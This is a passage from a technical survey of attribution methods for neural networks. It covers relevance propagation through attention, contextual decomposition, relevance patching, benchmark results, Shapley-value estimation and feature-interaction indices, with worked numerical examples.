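Freezing Φ(x) in an activation function has little effect on the explanation, because Φ(x) depends only on x, which receives the credit anyway. Freezing an attention weight can omit a word from the explanation if the weight depends on that word but the value comes from another.

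The equal split keeps such words in, but it needs further rules to reach them. Attention weights come from a softmax, which turns a list of numbers called logits into positive weights that sum to 1. Each logit is the product of a query from the token that reads and a key from the token it reads from. AttnLRP therefore splits the credit again between query and key, after passing it through the softmax. You and colleagues give the softmax rule as

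R(logit i) = logit i × (R(weight i) − weight i × total R of the weights)

For example, logits of 1.39 and 0 give weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the weights carry relevances of 2 and 0, the logits receive about 0.55 and 0, so most of the relevance is lost. Adding 1 to both logits leaves the weights unchanged, but the logits then receive about 0.95 and −0.40.

The equal split also depends on how the network groups its multiplications. You et al. illustrate this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes 2 × 3 first, the backward pass gives 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it computes 3 × 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. They also built two small image classifiers, using attention without softmax, that computed the same function in different orders. The two classifiers' attribution scores did not fully agree.

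Achtibat and colleagues tested their method, AttnLRP, on the language models LLaMA 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5, as well as on vision transformers, and reported that its attributions were more faithful than those of existing methods. AttnLRP needs about as much computation as a single backward pass.

### Contextual Decomposition

Murdoch and colleagues introduced Contextual Decomposition in 2018 for LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The user picks a word or phrase, and a modified forward pass, from input to output, splits every activation into β, the part due to the chosen words, and γ, the remainder. Scoring every word in a sentence takes one such pass per word.

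Linear layers process β and γ separately. At an activation function, the method approximates the Shapley value, which averages a part's effect over the orders in which the parts could be added. Suppose β = 3 and γ = −2 enter a ReLU, which outputs max(0, 1) = 1. Adding β first raises the output by 3, and adding it after γ raises the output by 1, so β's share is the average, 2. The same calculation gives γ a share of −1.

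Products are harder. If the chosen words account for 0.5 of a weight of 0.8 and for 4 of a value of 5, the product expands into four terms:

(0.5 + 0.3) × (4 + 1) = 2 + 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.3

The 2 comes from the chosen words alone, the 0.3 from the remainder alone, and the other 1.7 from the two together. The method needs a rule for which of these mixed terms count towards β. Jumelet and colleagues changed that rule in a 2019 version called Generalized Contextual Decomposition.

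Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, extended the 2019 version to attention. They compared an LSTM with a SHA-RNN, which combines an LSTM with a single attention head, and trained both on English and Dutch Wikipedia. In a sentence such as "The boys at the car greet", the model has to match the verb to "boys" and not to "car". The researchers measured how often the model preferred the correct verb form, and how often the subject received a higher score for the correct form than for the wrong one. For sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb, they found:

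| Model | Correct verb preferred | Subject scored higher for the correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| English LSTM | 93.3% | 54.6% |
| English SHA-RNN | 82.5% | 8.8% |
| Dutch LSTM | 98.5% | 70.0% |
| Dutch SHA-RNN | 91.5% | 20.7% |

When the subject was singular and the other noun plural, the second figure for the English SHA-RNN was 93.5%. Its subjects therefore scored higher for a singular verb almost regardless of whether they were singular or plural. In one type of plural sentence, the model chose the correct verb 98.2% of the time, but the attribution agreed in only 2.3% of cases.

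Jumelet and colleagues had explained a similar pattern in an LSTM as a default towards singular verbs. Kersten and colleagues found no such bias in their models' accuracy and left the cause open. The new rules might be responsible. For both softmax and normalisation, they set β to what the chosen words would produce alone and assign the rest, including every interaction, to γ, which isn't a Shapley division. Normalisation also removes scale, so a tiny contribution comes out as large as one a hundred times bigger in the same direction. The LSTM contains neither operation in this form, so the experiment can't separate the effect of attention on the model from the effect of the new rules on the scores.

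### Scoring components inside the network

The same calculations can stop before they reach the input and score a component inside the network, such as an attention head or a feed-forward layer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* used LRP in this way to measure the relevance of heads.

Researchers usually compare such scores with the results of activation patching. They run the model on an original prompt and on a second prompt that differs in one respect, then repeat the original run with one component's activation replaced by its value from the second run. The change in output is the component's effect. Each component needs its own run, which takes a lot of compute in a large model.

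Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It is gradient times input for internal activations, with the second prompt as the baseline:

estimated effect = (activation on second prompt − activation on original) × slope at the original

RelP (relevance patching) keeps this formula but replaces the slope with the coefficient from the LRP rules. It freezes attention weights and normalisation divisors, and splits relevance equally between the factors of other products. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on eight models and 100 pairs of prompts. In a typical prompt, Ben and Anna go to a shop and Ben gives a drink to someone. The correct next word is "Anna". For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching results was 0.006 for attribution patching and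 0.956 for RelP. The gains for attention outputs were smaller.

They also used RelP to find small groups of internal features that make verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-70M, a small language model. These groups preserved about as much of the model's performance as those found with Integrated Gradients, but RelP needed one backward pass instead of ten steps.

Anthropic's attribution graphs, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), use freezing to map whole chains of influence. The researchers replace the feed-forward layers with a trained substitute whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. They then hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for one prompt. This makes the direct path between features linear, so a feature's direct effect on a later one is its activation times a fixed number. The graph shows the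 strongest of these effects as arrows.

### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The circuit localisation track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) tests how well a method ranks the components responsible for a behaviour. The test keeps the top-ranked components and replaces the activations of the rest with values from a second prompt. It then measures how much of the model's preference for the original answer survives, where 0 means none and 1 means all. The test repeats this measurement as the share of components kept rises from 0.1% to 100%, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Scores can exceed 1 because removing components that work against the answer strengthens the preference.

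Arora and colleagues ran many methods on the benchmark in September 2026, together with their own, Matryoshka Attribution. They added a second measure, compactness, which is based on how often the model still prefers the original answer and gives more weight to small sets of components. These are averages on the validation set over 12 combinations of model and task, with attention heads and feed-forward layers as the components:

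| Method | Treatment of attention weights | Benchmark score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | ordinary gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | frozen | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP without freezing | ordinary gradient | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | ordinary gradient, averaged | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | equal split | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | learned ranking | 2.06 | 0.48 |

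The lowest figure depends partly on the implementation. A separate entry for attribution patching scored between 0.77 and 0.95 on the ten combinations with results.

Matryoshka Attribution learns to rank components by training a score for each one. At each step, it randomly picks how many components to keep and moves those with low scores towards their values on the second prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Because the number kept varies, the method learns one ordering that works for both small and large sets. On the official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, a version that ranks connections between components scored 5.6, while the runner-up scored 1.95.

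Part of that lead comes from training on almost the same quantity that the benchmark measures. On compactness, Matryoshka Attribution is barely ahead of Integrated Gradients. It is also narrower in scope than the other methods. It produces one ranking for a whole task, and adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so the scores are not contributions that add up to an output.

Activation patching did worse than AttnLRP on this benchmark. On the test set, it scored 0.92 below Matryoshka Attribution on average, while AttnLRP scored 0.74 below. Patching measures each component's exact effect while all the others are intact, but the benchmark removes many at once. So a close match to activation patching, which was RelP's main success, doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

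### When the frozen part is the explanation

A model should continue the text "Alice has the key and Bob has the map. Bob has the" with "map". The second "Bob" determines which object is correct. If it does so by raising the attention weight on "map", a method that freezes the weights credits only "map" for that step, not "Bob". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that attribution graphs can miss the interesting part of a computation in this way, when it lies in how the model computes its attention weights.

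One reply is that the frozen calculation is legitimate if the question is only which information produced the output, given where the model attended. A separate calculation can then take an attention logit as the score to explain. Anthropic researchers did this later in 2025, splitting each logit into terms for pairs of features. Since a logit is a product of query and key, the result is a list of interactions rather than one number per word.

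You and colleagues tested freezing by fine-tuning BERT to classify film reviews and comparing LRP scores with the effect of deleting each token. Freezing the attention weights matched these effects better than AttnLRP did, with most of the benefit in the middle and late layers. In earlier layers, the equal split could work better. They suggest that the softmax rule is misleading when attention is nearly even. Such attention may be only the model's default, or it may come from large logits that happen to be similar, in which case the local slope is a poor guide to the effect of removing a token. However, AttnLRP does better than CP-LRP on tests that insert or delete many parts in sequence, and deleting one token at a time counts each interaction in full for every word involved.

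The benchmark results for Ben-and-Anna prompts are also inconclusive about whether to freeze the attention weights. On GPT-2 Small, RelP scored 0.25, no better than a random ranking, and letting gradients flow through the attention weights raised this to 1.41. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same change lowered the score from 1.11 to 0.41. AttnLRP scored 1.40 and 1.88 on the two models, which makes it the safer choice for ranking components. For estimating the effect of deleting a single word, the BERT results support freezing the weights.

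## How Shapley values average over combinations of inputs

Unlike gradient methods and propagation rules, Shapley values can be computed from a network's outputs alone, so they also work on a model that a company offers as a service without releasing the weights. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. In attribution, the members are parts of the input and the earnings are the model's score.

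### Averaging over every order

The method starts with every part absent, adds the parts one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. It does this for every possible order, and a part's Shapley value is the average of its changes. "Not good" has two orders:

| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | −1 | −1 |
| "good", then "not" | −5 | +3 |
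| Average | −3 | +1 |

The word added second receives the whole interaction of −4. Each word is second in one of the two orders, so its average over both orders is its score alone plus half the interaction.

Let v(S) be the value function's output for a coalition S. With d parts there are d! orders, but many of them place the same parts ahead of part i. Grouping those orders together gives the usual formula:

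φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions that leave out i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which the parts in S, and no others, come before i. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three parts. The first part adds 7 to the empty coalition, 7 to either of the other parts alone, and 2 to both of them together. The fractions for these four coalitions are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the first part's Shapley value is 7/3 + 7/6 + 7/6 + 2/3, or about 5.33. Its score would be 7 if it were tested alone and 2 if it were deleted from the full set.

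### The properties that single it out

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four properties together. These properties resemble the axioms for Integrated Gradients but refer to coalitions. Efficiency is completeness with the empty coalition as the baseline. Symmetry requires equal scores for two parts that make the same difference to every coalition. The null player property corresponds to the dummy axiom, and linearity applies to sums of value functions instead of sums of networks.

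These properties determine the Shapley value uniquely because any value function is a sum of simple terms, each of which adds a fixed amount when all the parts in a particular group are present. The properties require each term to be split equally among the parts in its group, by the same argument that gave −3 and +1 under Integrated Gradients. The Shapley value therefore gives each word half of an interaction between two words and a third of an interaction among three. Measuring the interaction itself requires a separate number, called an interaction index.

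### Comparison with Integrated Gradients

Although Integrated Gradients has similar properties to the Shapley value, it can give different scores. One example is f = a²b at the input (1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0). The Shapley value uses f only at the four points where each input has either its baseline value or its actual value. There, f is 1 if both inputs have their actual values and 0 otherwise, so the whole output comes from their interaction and each input gets 1/2.

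Integrated Gradients follows the straight line on which both inputs equal α. The slope for a is 2ab = 2α², which averages 2/3, and the slope for b is a² = α², which averages 1/3. a²b and ab have the same values at the corners, but the square changes the slopes in between.

A word is either in a sentence or not, so for text only the corners are real inputs. An instrument's loudness can take any value, and for such an input the 2/3 may be more informative. Near (1, 1), a 1% rise in a raises the output by about 2%, and the same rise in b raises it by 1%.

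Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, note that Integrated Gradients computes Aumann-Shapley values, which in game theory apply to infinitely many players who each matter very little. If a and b were cut into thousands of thin slices and the slices were added in random order, both inputs would rise at nearly the same rate, along the straight line. Ancona and colleagues doubt that these values suit a model with a few inputs that each have a large effect.

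They also add a fifth property, continuity, and state that only the Shapley value has all five. Continuity requires nearly identical inputs to get nearly identical scores. Integrated Gradients can violate it when a network has kinks. For f = max(a, b) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to a at the input (1, 0.99) and all of it to b at (0.99, 1). The Shapley values for a and b change only from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.495 and 0.505.

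### What absence means

For "not good", the value function was a table of four known scores. For a real model, someone has to decide what the network receives in place of the absent parts. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three kinds of value function, which would fill the gap in "The film was not ___" as follows:

| Value function | What replaces an absent part | Possible filler |
|---|---|---|
| Single reference | a fixed baseline | a padding token |
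| Interventional | values from the data, whatever the kept parts are | "Tuesday" |
| Conditional | values that are plausible given the kept parts | "boring" |

The interventional and conditional versions run the model on many fillers and average the outputs. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) use padding tokens as filler, which they call the common practice for text.

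Interventional and conditional scores agree in general only if the inputs are independent. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. Suppose x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, x₂ matches it 90% of the time, and the input to explain is (1, 1). The output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two scores must add up to 0.5. The interventional score is 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Knowing that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, so the conditional score is 0.3 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂.

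Crediting an input that the model ignores can be useful, even though it looks like an error. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, mention redlining, where a lender discriminates through a stand-in such as the applicant's neighbourhood. If x₁ is the neighbourhood and x₂ is the applicant's race, the conditional score shows a connection between race and the model's output that the interventional score misses.

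Conditional scores also depend on which inputs the user decides to list. Suppose the word "good" and a thumbs-up symbol always appear together in reviews. In the "not good" example, listing the symbol as a third input changes the score of "not" from −3 to about −3.67 under Kumar and colleagues' formulas, even though neither the model nor the review has changed. "Good" and the symbol get about 0.83 each, a total of 1.67, whereas "good" alone had 1. Estimating plausible completions also requires a separate model of how the inputs are related, which has its own errors.

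Interventional scores have the opposite fault, because computing them means running the network on inputs that never occur. "The film was not Tuesday" is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles real reviews. Padding tokens and silence raise the same problem. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real data but not on the artificial inputs that a popular Shapley program generates, so the program's explanations made the models look fair.

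*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends interventional and conditional scores for different questions. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what drives the model, and interventional scores were the better guide to changing its prediction. A biologist may care more about which genes matter than about which genes one model uses. In an experiment on gene activity, conditional scores identified more of the genes that mattered when the model relied on only a few inputs. Interventional scores improved when the researchers trained a model that spread its weight across correlated genes, so choosing a different model can partly replace choosing a different value function.

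### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling averages over randomly drawn orders instead of all of them. One order of d parts takes d + 1 runs of the model and gives one measurement of each part's contribution.

The estimates have no systematic error, but checking completeness does not detect their random error. The changes within any single order add up to the full difference, so the total is exact after one order, even when the individual scores are far off. With Integrated Gradients, estimation error can show up as a gap between the total and the full difference.

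Running each order backwards as well usually reduces the error. If a model had interactions only between pairs of parts, one order and its reverse would give the exact Shapley values. Each part would enter once before and once after every other part, so it would receive half of each of its interactions, as in the table for "not good".

Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *TRACE* how few evaluations can be practical. They asked five audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings, whether a certain sound occurred, how often it occurred or whether it came before another. To see which moments affected the answer, they cut each 10-second recording into 20 half-second windows and replaced absent windows with zeros. The 20 windows form 1,048,576 coalitions, but the researchers ran only 200 evaluations for each question and model, which still came to seven million runs across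 7,000 questions and five models.

Their program removes the windows one by one until the recording is silent and then restores them, which takes 2 × 20 + 1 = 41 evaluations. A budget of 200 evaluations covers four complete passes with 36 left over, although the main text gives the number as five. Each pass measures the effect of a window twice, so a score is based on about eight to ten measurements, out of 524,288 possible combinations of the other 19 windows. With finer windows, each score would have been based on fewer measurements, because a single pass over 50 windows takes 101 evaluations.

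Morais and colleagues left the variation between repeated estimates to future work and limited their claims to averages over thousands of questions. They also did not interpret differences of less than about 0.05 between models in the share of attribution that falls on the relevant sound. All five models lie between 0.259 and 0.306, so they cannot be ranked. Averaging does not remove all the effects of noise, because the shares use positive or absolute scores, and random errors in irrelevant windows tend to add to those windows' share instead of cancelling out.

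### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced, turns the calculation into a linear regression. It looks for the additive summary that best fits the value function:

minimise Σ_S w(S) · [ β₀ + Σ_{i in S} βᵢ − v(S) ]²

w(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

Here C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the summary must match both of them exactly. A program can use a very large weight instead, such as the one million that *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) mentions. As *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains, these weights make the best-fitting coefficients βᵢ equal to the Shapley values.

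For "not good", the two exact matches fix β₀ at 0 and the sum of the coefficients at −2. The single words have equal weights, and the best fit is −3 for "not" and +1 for "good". Each coefficient differs by 2 from the score of its word alone, because the summary has no term for the interaction between the two words.

With 20 parts, a coalition of one part has a weight of 0.05 and a coalition of ten parts has a weight of about 0.000001. Individual coalitions therefore have the most influence when they are very small or very large. But there are 184,756 coalitions of ten parts and only 20 of one part, so a program that samples in proportion to the weights still draws coalitions of ten parts about a fifth as often as coalitions of one. *PolySHAP* (2026) recommends a later scheme that draws every size equally often and gives better estimates.

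Each run of the model helps estimate all the scores, which makes the regression efficient when the model is nearly additive. *Shapley Values* (2025) notes that the estimates for an exactly additive model are exact once the sampled coalitions vary enough to tell the parts apart. For other models, KernelSHAP has a small bias that disappears with more samples. Rozemberczki and colleagues report that sampling each coalition together with its complement (the parts it leaves out) made the estimates converge about ten times as fast.

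*Adalina* (2026) shows that an unbiased version of KernelSHAP needs a number of evaluations proportional to d · log d / ε², where d is the number of parts in the input and ε is the combined error of all the scores. Doubling the number of parts therefore slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations, whereas halving the error quadruples it. For 20 parts and outputs between −1 and 1, about 177,000 evaluations guarantee a combined error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and a well-behaved model could need far fewer.

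### Measured error against budget

Yang and colleagues measured how much the estimates vary in practice. They explained a BERT classifier's verdicts on 500 Yelp reviews, repeated each calculation with five random seeds and compared the resulting rankings of the words:

| Method and budget | Rank correlation between runs | Top-five words in common | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
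| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 |

With 200 samples, a common number in published work, two runs on the same review shared on average only about one of their five most important words. Permutation sampling with only 25 orders of a 100-word review requires running the model about 2,500 times. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples was as stable as permutation sampling (0.76 against 0.75) and took less time. Stability fell as texts grew longer and was already much lower at 20 tokens.

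A small numerical difference between runs does not mean that they rank the words similarly. With 25 samples, the mean squared difference between runs rounded to zero, but the rankings were almost unrelated. A regression with far fewer samples than words probably returns scores close to zero, which differ little in size but fall in a random order.

Noise of this kind can also be mistaken for a difference between models. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) treated 100 adjectives as input parts and measured how adding them to a prompt affected five language models' answers to exam questions. It sampled 200 coalitions for each of 285 questions, scored each answer only as right or wrong, and combined the results across questions. The rankings of influential adjectives barely correlated between models, except for two OpenAI models, whose correlation was 0.44. The models may differ,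 but noisy estimates would also produce low correlations. Comparing two independent estimates for the same model would show how much of the disagreement comes from sampling.

Yang and colleagues avoided most of the computation by training a second model to predict the scores from the text. Trained on 5,000 examples, the model took less than 50 milliseconds per review and produced the same scores every time. Its accuracy still depends on the estimates it was trained on.

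### Passing distributions through the network

Ancona and colleagues' method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), uses a calculation inside the network instead of sampling coalitions. It estimates the average effect of adding part i to random coalitions of each size k, then averages over the sizes.

For combinations of a given size, each unit in the first layer adds up a random selection of weighted inputs. DASP treats this sum as normally distributed and computes its mean and variance. Later layers process a mean and a variance for each unit instead of a single number. A linear layer multiplies the means by its weights and the variances by the squares of its weights. At a ReLU, an input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives an average output of about 0.4, whereas running the network on the mean alone would give 0. DASP does the calculation with and without part i and takes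 the difference between the two average outputs.

Covering every size for every part takes on the order of d² evaluations instead of 2^d, and using only a few sizes reduces this further. Each evaluation takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary run. The researchers tested DASP on a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, sex and 16 measurements of the voice. With 18 parts, they could calculate exact Shapley values for 100 cases, using 262,144 runs for each. DASP came closer to these values than Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or deletion. Sampling methods needed significantly more evaluations to become more accurate than DASP.

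Sampling methods could overtake DASP because more runs shrink their error. Part of DASP's error comes from assuming that the units in a layer are independent and normally distributed, and more computation does not correct that. DASP also needs a rule for each operation in the network. The tests used networks with linear, convolutional, ReLU and pooling layers, so a transformer would need further rules for attention and normalisation.

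### Whether the properties suit explanation

Ancona and colleagues argue that the unique set of properties justifies using Shapley values for attribution. Kumar and colleagues reply that the properties come from a problem about sharing payoffs and need not describe a good explanation. They especially criticize linearity, which they call additivity. They quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who described it as "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and the null player property.

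Without linearity, a rule could give nothing to null players and divide the output equally among everyone else. That would be useless for a linear model, since an input with a large effect would score the same as one with a tiny effect. Linearity rules this out for additive models, but Kumar and colleagues show that the Shapley value still divides the output equally when a model multiplies its inputs. If the inputs are independent and average zero, each factor in a product of d inputs gets f(x)/d. For 10 × 0.1 = 1, both factors score 0.5, even though adding 1 to the first raises the output by 0.1 and adding 1 to the second raises it by 10.

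In another of their examples, a person wants a better result from a model that computes f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 with a variance of 1. The person has x = 1, so the output is 2. The average output is 0, so x gets a score of +2. Any change to x would lower the output, because 2 is the maximum, but the person might conclude from the positive score that a higher x would help.

Both examples show that a Shapley value is a poor guide to the effect of a small change. A defender can answer that it instead measures the difference between having an input and not having it. Setting either factor of the product to zero removes the entire output, so equal shares are reasonable by that standard. Linearity, though it comes from game theory, is also useful for neural networks. The TRACE researchers explained the margin between a model's scores for "yes" and "no", and linearity guarantees that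 the attribution for the margin equals the attribution for "yes" minus that for "no".

Kumar and colleagues' objection about comparisons is harder to answer. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, but a Shapley value averages over many comparisons other than the one they asked about. Choosing a baseline that matches the question helps by fixing the outcome to compare with, but the value is still an average over coalitions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also proves that inputs irrelevant to a decision can score higher than relevant ones.

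The uniqueness theorem is therefore a weak argument for using Shapley values everywhere. Kumar and colleagues accept them in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation. Dividing a yes-or-no margin among windows of sound, with silence as the baseline, comes close to such a setting if enough combinations are sampled for the scores to stabilize.

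## Interactions between inputs and how to measure them

A Shapley value combines an input part's own effect with its share of each interaction it is involved in, so a reader can't tell from the total how much came from each. Interaction scores separate these effects by giving an additional number to each pair of input parts, and sometimes to each triple or larger group. The result matches the network's behavior more closely but takes longer to compute and read.

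### The pairwise difference

For two parts i and j, and a coalition S that contains neither of them, the pairwise difference is

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

where v is the value function. With S empty, this is the −4 of "not good". In a longer text the difference can depend on which other words are present. Suppose the sentiment model also knows the word "very":

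| Words the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "very" | 0 |
| "good" | +3 |
| "not very" | −1 |
| "not good" | −2 |
| "very good" | +5 |
| "not very good" | −3 |

The difference for "not" and "good" is −4 without "very" and −7 with it. The extra −3 is a three-way interaction, the part of the phrase's score that the single words and pairs do not explain. The total score of "not very good" is −3, the sum of −1 for "not", +3 for "good", −4 for "not" with "good", +2 for "very" with "good" and −3 for all three.

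These effects, each measured from the empty text, are called Möbius coefficients. Together with the score for the empty text, they reproduce every row of the table. But d parts have 2^d − 1 coefficients, so a full list is as long as the table of the value function. A usable summary has to stop at some group size, usually pairs, and needs a rule for handling interactions among larger groups.

### Two ways to share out the larger interactions

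The Shapley interaction index averages the pairwise difference over coalitions:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] · Δᵢⱼ(S)

For "not" and "good", the two coalitions are the empty one and "very", each with a weight of ½, so the index is −5.5. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, which works for groups of any size and reduces to the Shapley value for a single part.

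This index gives each pair half of every three-way interaction it belongs to and a third of every four-way interaction. A triple contains three pairs, so the pair scores together include its three-way interaction one and a half times.

The Shapley-Taylor index avoids the double counting. The user chooses a maximum group size. Smaller groups keep their Möbius coefficients, and groups of the maximum size divide the larger interactions equally. If the maximum is two, each pair gets a third of a three-way interaction or a sixth of a four-way one, because four parts form six pairs. The scores then satisfy completeness:

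| | Shapley value | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −4 | −4 | −1 |
| "very" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| "not" and "very" | | −1.5 | −1 |
| "not" and "good" | | −5.5 | −5 |
| "very" and "good" | | +0.5 | +1 |
| Sum | −3 | −9.5 | −3 |

"Very" has a Shapley value of 0, although it adds 2 to the score of "good" and subtracts 1 from the score of "not good". The pair scores show these effects, but they also change the meaning of the other rows. In the last column, "not" scores only −1, which is its effect in an otherwise empty text, and most of its effect in the phrase is counted in the score for its pair with "good".

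The number of scores grows quickly with group size. Twenty parts form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples. Each score also becomes harder to estimate as groups get larger. For a standard sampling estimator of the Shapley interaction index, Thies and colleagues bound the variance by a quantity proportional to d^(k−1) divided by the number of sampled coalitions, where d is the number of parts and k is the group size, for groups of at least two. With 100 parts, keeping that bound constant takes 100 times as many samples for triples as for pairs.

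### Interactions in BERT and GPT-2

Singhvi and colleagues kept the cost down by looking only at pairs and measuring each pair in a single context, the full input. They call their measure a Shapley-Taylor index, but as written it compares four outputs and does not average over coalitions:

interaction(A, B) = ‖f(x) − f(x without A) − f(x without B) + f(x without A and B)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

The output here is a vector with one number for each word the model might predict, and the bars stand for the vector's length. For "not good" the formula gives 4/2 = 2. The result is never negative, so it shows how strongly two tokens interact but not whether they reinforce or cancel each other.

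The language models were BERT-base, which fills in a hidden token using the tokens on both sides, and GPT-2, which predicts the next token from the tokens before it. Singhvi and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia, cut them to 50 tokens and replaced tokens with padding. In both models, interactions were weaker when the two tokens were farther apart and when the pair was farther from the predicted token. At short distances, GPT-2 had much stronger interactions than BERT.

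They then compared the interactions with grammar. A parser links each word to the word it depends on, and the syntactic distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Words close together in a sentence also tend to be close in its grammar, so they calculated a separate correlation for each combination of the two positional distances. They left out combinations without a statistically significant correlation. In all the others the correlation was negative, meaning that grammatically closer words tended to interact more. The correlations were stronger in BERT, especially for words far apart in the sentence.

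BERT and GPT-2 also differed on idioms such as "break a leg". In BERT, two tokens from the same idiom interacted more than an average pair at all distances, but in GPT-2 they did so only at longer distances. By contrast, in XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, pieces of a single word interacted less than adjacent tokens in general. This was true in English, German and Turkish. The researchers suggest that removing one piece takes away little information because it is easy to guess from the rest of the word.

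Some of the difference between BERT and GPT-2 could come from the experimental set-up. GPT-2 has no token trained to represent missing input, and the researchers converted the outputs to probabilities, a step that can itself create interactions.

### Interactions in speech

For speech, Singhvi and colleagues used wav2vec2-base-960h, a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 960 hours of English, and recordings of 1,570 voices from the Common Voice collection. A separate program marked where each speech sound began and ended. The researchers measured interactions between consecutive short stretches of audio near these boundaries, replacing removed stretches with silence.

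Phoneticians have long known that neighbouring consonants shape the sound of a vowel, so a listener needs context to identify it. Many consonants are easier to recognise alone. The model's interactions fit this account. Within a 0.15-second interval around the boundary, they were stronger between a consonant and a vowel than between two consonants. Among consonants, those that leave the mouth relatively open, and so resemble vowels, generally interacted more with their neighbours than those that close it, such as "p" and "t". The sound "w" was an exception.

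The exact boundary between two speech sounds is partly a matter of convention, as Singhvi and colleagues acknowledge, because the mouth moves continuously from one to the next. Replacing a sound with silence creates a less obvious problem, because it changes the signal much more for a vowel, which is loud, than for a consonant like "p", which includes a moment when almost no sound comes out. Some of the stronger interactions around vowels may therefore come from the larger change to the input. Replacing the audio with noise of matching loudness would help show whether they do.

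### Testing the methods on known rules

Nobody knows which words a model combines when it processes natural text, so a method's results may match what a linguist expects without reflecting what the model does. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) therefore trained small networks on artificial languages with known rules.

In the simplest language, the first two symbols of a string must be identical and the rest are random. A network had to distinguish valid strings such as "aabcb" from strings with one of the first two symbols changed, such as "cabcb". The tests included only networks that reached 100% accuracy on training and test data. Such a network must compare the first two symbols, so a good method should give that pair the strongest interaction. The second language was correctly nested round and square brackets, in which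 each opening bracket should interact most with the one that closes it.

The researchers scored each method by how highly it ranked the correct partner, with 1 for always first and about 0.5 for a random ranking. These are some of the results for brackets:

| Method | Zero embedding | Other bracket type | Valid strings | Plausible completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.989 |
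| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | not tested |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | not tested |

Each column shows what replaces the brackets when they are absent. Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients twice, the second time to the scores from the first, to find how much one input contributes to another's score. Archipelago divides the input into groups and scores each group by presenting it to the model without the rest of the input.

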